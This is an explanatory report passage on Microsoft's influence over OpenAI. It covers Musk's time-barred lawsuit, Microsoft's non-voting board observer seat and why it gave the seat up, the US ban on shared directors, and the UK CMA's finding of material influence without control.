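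A more defensible version of Musk's argument is that Microsoft had a say in the charity's board without any formal role there. The CMA accepted this, finding that Altman had consulted Microsoft on the board's membership once the directors had agreed in principle to his return, but it also found that Microsoft's role was "not decisive". The published decision does not give the reason for the second finding, and the one document it cites there is dated 1 August 2024, more than eight months after the event. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on the texts, which on the whole support the CMA's finding.

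Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, GeekWire reported. The board was legally free to do so, and the choice of Summers shows that Nadella's side did not always get its way. But Altman would not have asked whether Microsoft could "live with it" if he had been free to ignore the answer. He was about to resume running a company that depended on Microsoft for its compute.

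Shivon Zilis saw the episode as a defeat for the charity. As a director, she had voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment, but she testified that her view of OpenAI had changed, partly because of Nadella's involvement in restoring Altman. She said the safeguards for the mission seemed to have been ripped out or to have lost their "teeth" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Zilis had left the board months before the firing, works for Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her testimony is better evidence of how Musk's side saw the episode than of what happened in the negotiations.

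### The claim against Microsoft

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, that is, of knowingly helping OpenAI's leaders betray the purpose of his donations. He also alleged that Microsoft had helped engineer a "coup" in November 2023 and seize the board. Microsoft's lawyer Jay Jurata explained in Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that, to succeed, Musk had to show that Microsoft actually knew of a breach and substantially assisted it, and that he had sued in time.

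Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had thought the claim strong enough for a jury, writing in January 2026 that Musk had "identified considerable evidence raising a triable issue of fact" about Microsoft's knowledge (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). One important exhibit was a March 2018 email in which Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. Scott testified that he was thinking of Reid Hoffman, another donor, and was writing as a sceptic assessing a deal. Microsoft's lawyers argued that nobody had told the company about any conditions on Musk's donations.

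The defendants' best evidence on timing was a September 2020 tweet in which Musk described OpenAI as captured by Microsoft. He filed the federal case nearly four years later, in August 2024, and the limit for a claim of breach of charitable trust was three years. GeekWire reported that in his closing argument, Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen asked the jurors to remember "the tweet" above all. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

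On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason as those against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims.

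The jury therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped. Even a verdict on those questions might not have settled the argument about November 2023, because the jurors could have decided what Microsoft knew about Musk's donations without deciding whether its job offer brought Altman back.

The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Some of his other claims against OpenAI were still pending, so he needed permission to appeal before the whole case ended. By 22 May he had asked for it, and OpenAI opposed the request. According to Fortune, Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported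 the jury's answer. An appeal would probably deal only with that question of timing, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, and would not examine Microsoft's conduct in November 2023.

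## What was the observer seat, and why did Microsoft give it up?

Nadella had called the new board a first step. On 29 November 2023, the day the new directors took office, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the charity's board. Microsoft gave up the seat the following July, while regulators in Europe and the United States were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

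### A place in the room without a vote

A board observer may attend board meetings and see confidential papers but cannot vote on decisions such as appointing or dismissing a chief executive. An observer can influence the directors only by talking to them.

A director also has legal duties that an observer usually lacks. Directors must act with care and in the interests of the organisation, which at OpenAI's charity meant putting its mission first even if that hurt a large investor. An observer normally has to honour only the contract that created the role, which usually includes a promise of confidentiality.

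Directors can generally see any of the organisation's records, while an observer can see only what the contract and the board allow. Many boards ask observers to leave while they discuss legal advice or a deal with the observer's employer. Microsoft and OpenAI do not appear to have published the terms of their arrangement, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's observer had to leave when the directors discussed Microsoft.

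Altman revealed the seat in November without saying who would fill it, according to Thurrott, a site that covers Microsoft. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) dates Microsoft's right to appoint an observer to December 2023. On 5 January 2024, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Picks Dee Templeton as OpenAI Board Observer* reported, citing one anonymous source, that Templeton had joined and already begun attending meetings. Musk's lawyers later said she began serving in November, which is probably too early because Microsoft did not yet have the right to appoint anyone.

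Microsoft later wrote that it had "accepted" the role, but Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* reported that the company had pushed for it. That account fits better with Nadella's November complaints about surprises and his demand for governance changes.

### Dee Templeton

Deannah "Dee" Templeton joined Microsoft in 1998 as the first woman in a technical job at its New Zealand office. By 2024 she was vice-president for technology and research partnerships and operations, reporting to Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. Bloomberg reported that her team managed some of Microsoft's technical partnerships, including its work with OpenAI.

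Microsoft had therefore chosen someone who dealt with OpenAI in her regular job. She could follow a technical discussion, but anything she heard about OpenAI's need for compute or its talks with other partners was relevant to her work for Microsoft.

Almost no information is public about what Templeton did in the meetings. In its July 2024 letter giving up the seat, Microsoft said the role had "provided insights into the board's activities without compromising its independence". This confirms that Microsoft learned something from the seat, but not what it learned or who at the company heard about it.

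At a February 2025 hearing in Musk's case, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she had "significant concerns" about Templeton's role. She doubted that an observer would keep such information to herself, and said that if Templeton was not there to pass on what she heard, "there would be no point for her to be there" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn’t stopped*). The judge was reasoning from the purpose of such a seat and had no evidence in front of her of what Templeton had told her colleagues.

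Even an observer might not have known in advance about Altman's dismissal, because the directors could act in writing without holding a meeting.

### The regulators

Microsoft gained the seat just as regulators began to ask whether the events of November had given it control of OpenAI. The CMA began inviting comments on 8 December 2023 for its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The formal inquiry began only on 4 March 2025, a day before the CMA announced its decision, so the CMA did nearly all the work in the preceding 15 months.

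The CMA had twice declined to investigate the partnership. It declined in 2019 because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. It declined again after Microsoft sent it a briefing note in February 2023 about a new agreement with OpenAI, because it decided that Microsoft's influence had probably not changed since 2019. Microsoft's part in Altman's return gave the CMA a reason to look again.

On 9 January 2024, the European Commission announced that it was checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI "might be reviewable under the EU Merger Regulation" (*Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds*, 2024). Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said in a speech on 28 June that the Commission had examined whether Microsoft had acquired lasting control of OpenAI and concluded that it had not (reprinted in IEU Monitoring, 2024). She said that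 the January 2023 investment, Altman's firing and return, and the resulting observer seat had prompted the review.

Vestager announced in the same speech that the Commission was asking for more information about the companies' agreement, this time under its general antitrust rules. It wanted to know whether exclusivity clauses could harm competitors. Fortune (2024) reported that officials were asking Microsoft's rivals about the clauses.

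In the United States, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced a market inquiry in January 2024 into investments and partnerships between AI developers and the large cloud companies. The FTC uses such inquiries to gather information, and opening one does not mean it suspects a company of breaking the law.

### The letter of 9 July 2024

Microsoft resigned the seat in a letter to OpenAI on 9 July 2024, "effective immediately". It wrote that it had taken the role while OpenAI was rebuilding its board, had since seen "significant progress from the newly formed board", and no longer considered its "limited role as an observer" necessary. Microsoft thanked OpenAI's leaders and board for their support "as we made this decision". Axios inferred from this wording that the companies had already discussed the resignation.

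Apple had also been about to get an observer seat. In June, it had announced a partnership with OpenAI that would let its voice assistant, Siri, send questions to ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported in the week before Microsoft's letter that the Apple executive Phil Schiller would take the seat. After Microsoft resigned, OpenAI decided to have no observers.

OpenAI replaced the observer seats with regular meetings for main partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and investors such as Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital. Chan (2024), in *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies*, reported that OpenAI would use the meetings to update them on its progress and strengthen collaboration on safety and security. An observer could hear the directors deliberate, but at these meetings OpenAI could choose what to tell its partners.

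### Did regulators drive Microsoft out?

Most press coverage linked the resignation to the antitrust inquiries. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer at the British firm Fladgate, told Chan it was "not hard to conclude" that the scrutiny had heavily influenced Microsoft's decision. Axios wrote that leaving removed "a potential sticking point" with regulators. Both inferred this from the timing, and neither cited anyone at Microsoft who gave that reason.

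According to the CMA's decision, Microsoft sent the regulator a submission on 8 July, the day before the letter, arguing that OpenAI acted independently and citing the Apple partnership as an example. That argument was easier to make without an observer on OpenAI's board, which may also help explain the timing. The CMA later counted the end of the observer right among the signs that Microsoft's influence had limits.

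Microsoft's stated reason is plausible too. The board had grown from the three directors who took over in November to eight by July, including Altman, and a larger board with more outsiders was less likely to dismiss its chief executive without consulting anyone. The European Commission had also just found that Microsoft, which still held the seat, did not control OpenAI, so the seat alone did not make the investment a merger under EU law.

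Apple's arrival may also have made the seat less attractive. In *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*, Meyer (2024) quoted a retired chair of a listed company who doubted that directors could speak candidly in front of major customers. Meyer thought the problem would be worse with two competing customers in the room. OpenAI could hardly have discussed its terms with either company in front of the other.

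Microsoft probably gave up the seat mainly because of antitrust pressure. The seat carried no vote, Microsoft could talk to Altman whenever it liked, and regulators on two continents were asking how much control it had over OpenAI. But this is an inference. The documents establish only that the inquiries were under way and that Microsoft gave a different reason for leaving.

### The ban on shared directors

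The seat also raised a problem under US antitrust law. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at once, unless their competing sales are small. The ban applies without proof that the overlap harmed competition, because it is meant to remove the opportunity for rivals to coordinate or swap sensitive information. Microsoft and OpenAI were partners, but both developed AI models and sold chatbots.

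Musk filed his federal case in August 2024 and added a Section 8 claim in November, arguing that Templeton's role broke the ban. The claim also covered Reid Hoffman, who had been on the boards of both companies until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. Musk asked the court to forbid any such overlap in future and to stop Microsoft and OpenAI from benefiting from information they had shared.

On 10 January 2025, the Justice Department and the FTC, which enforce the Clayton Act, argued in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* that calling someone an "observer" does not avoid the ban. An observer might count as a director, for example if a company used the role to attend meetings the law would otherwise bar it from.

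The agencies also argued that leaving a board does not by itself end a claim, because a company may keep sensitive information after its representative leaves. They took no position on the facts of Musk's case, so they did not accuse Templeton or Microsoft of breaking the law.

Three FTC commissioners had already raised this concern in August 2023, three months before OpenAI offered Microsoft the seat. They warned in another case that an observer could give competing firms access to each other's confidential information. In December 2024 the Justice Department announced that the Chinese technology company Tencent had given up its right to appoint directors or observers at Epic Games, an American game developer, after the department examined the arrangement.

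The agencies' position on observers also had Republican support. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) objected to a separate argument in the filing about the FTC Act but backed the rest. Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, joined him.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim on 4 March 2025 without deciding whether an observer can count as a director. She held that Musk and his fellow plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). Templeton had left four months before they added it.

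Under an older Supreme Court ruling, a defendant usually cannot get a lawsuit dismissed by stopping the disputed conduct after the suit begins. The judge held that this rule does not preserve a claim over conduct that ended before anyone sued. The plaintiffs had to show that Microsoft was about to place someone on OpenAI's board again, and they had no evidence of that.

Musk's side also argued that Templeton had left only because antitrust regulators were suspicious. The judge replied that Musk's side had presented "no concrete evidence of such suspicion". Vestager's speech would have been evidence of it, because she had named the observer seat as one reason for the EU's review, but it would not have shown why Microsoft gave up the seat.

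Microsoft made the seat much harder to challenge in court by leaving when it did. Musk filed his federal case less than a month after the letter. If Templeton had still held the seat when he added the claim, the judge would probably have had to decide whether the ban applied to her.

### What the CMA decided

British merger law recognises three levels of control, and a company can trigger a review by moving up from one to the next. The lowest is material influence, where a company can affect another's policy, for example through a right to veto proposals. The next is de facto control, where it can determine that policy. The highest is a controlling interest, which normally means a majority of the votes. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims.

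The CMA was too late to review the material influence that Microsoft had held over OpenAI since 2019. It could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA acknowledged that there is no "bright line" between the two, so it looked at how the relationship worked in practice as well as at the contracts.

On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. Microsoft could pressure OpenAI through its funding, supply of compute and rights to OpenAI's technology. But OpenAI had found new investors, arranged compute from other suppliers and made deals that did not suit Microsoft.

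The observer seat played a small part in this reasoning, and recent changes to the compute contracts mattered more. On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced that it had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. It also kept exclusivity over the service through which outside developers use OpenAI's models.

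Microsoft had also let OpenAI build capacity with other suppliers, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to join SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX in Stargate, a data-centre venture that planned to spend an initial $100 billion.

The CMA wrote that it reached its conclusion "particularly in light of" OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for compute. It assessed Microsoft's control over OpenAI as of the decision, and did not say what it would have concluded before the contracts changed. The decision is therefore weaker evidence about whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI in November 2023, when OpenAI still had to buy all its compute from Microsoft.

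Because the CMA found no change of control, it had no jurisdiction to review the partnership as a merger. The CMA had worried that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models in markets where Microsoft was already strong, such as cloud services and office software. It never decided whether that was happening, and it said its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

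### What Microsoft kept

After giving up the seat, Microsoft could no longer observe the board's discussions directly, but it had other ways of finding out what OpenAI was doing. The companies' agreements provided for regular contact between their senior decision-makers and required OpenAI to disclose certain information about its technology. Microsoft also kept the far more valuable right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure.

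OpenAI soon needed that approval. By the autumn of 2024 it was planning to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would make it easier to raise money. On 17 October, three months after Microsoft's letter, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position in the restructuring to increase its influence. The CMA removed the details from the published decision, but it thought the way Microsoft may have used its right was consistent with a high degree of influence. OpenAI was not a neutral witness, since it stood to gain if regulators pressed Microsoft to accept its plan.

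OpenAI's internal name for the restructuring was "Project Watershed", according to GeekWire. OpenAI announced the plan in December 2024, but it and Microsoft did not sign a memorandum of understanding until 11 September 2025, when they gave themselves 45 days to settle the terms. The recapitalisation followed in October. It left Microsoft with about 27% of the new company, and OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

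An observer could have listened to the directors discuss the restructuring but not stopped it. Because the restructuring needed Microsoft's consent, OpenAI had to offer terms Microsoft would accept. The change to ordinary shares also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns.

Microsoft still does not choose OpenAI's directors. Only the OpenAI Foundation, as the charity is now called, appoints them, although its stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), last updated in October 2026, lists Microsoft with 27% and the Foundation with 26%. Both figures match the 2025 recapitalisation, so they may not reflect dilution from any shares issued since.

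The companies have also loosened their ties. In June, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that a rewritten agreement left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. If Microsoft wanted another observer seat, it would now have a harder time arguing that the two companies are partners rather than competitors.

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total, and more than it made from either Xbox or search and advertising. Losing OpenAI's business would hurt Microsoft too, which limits how far it can push OpenAI.
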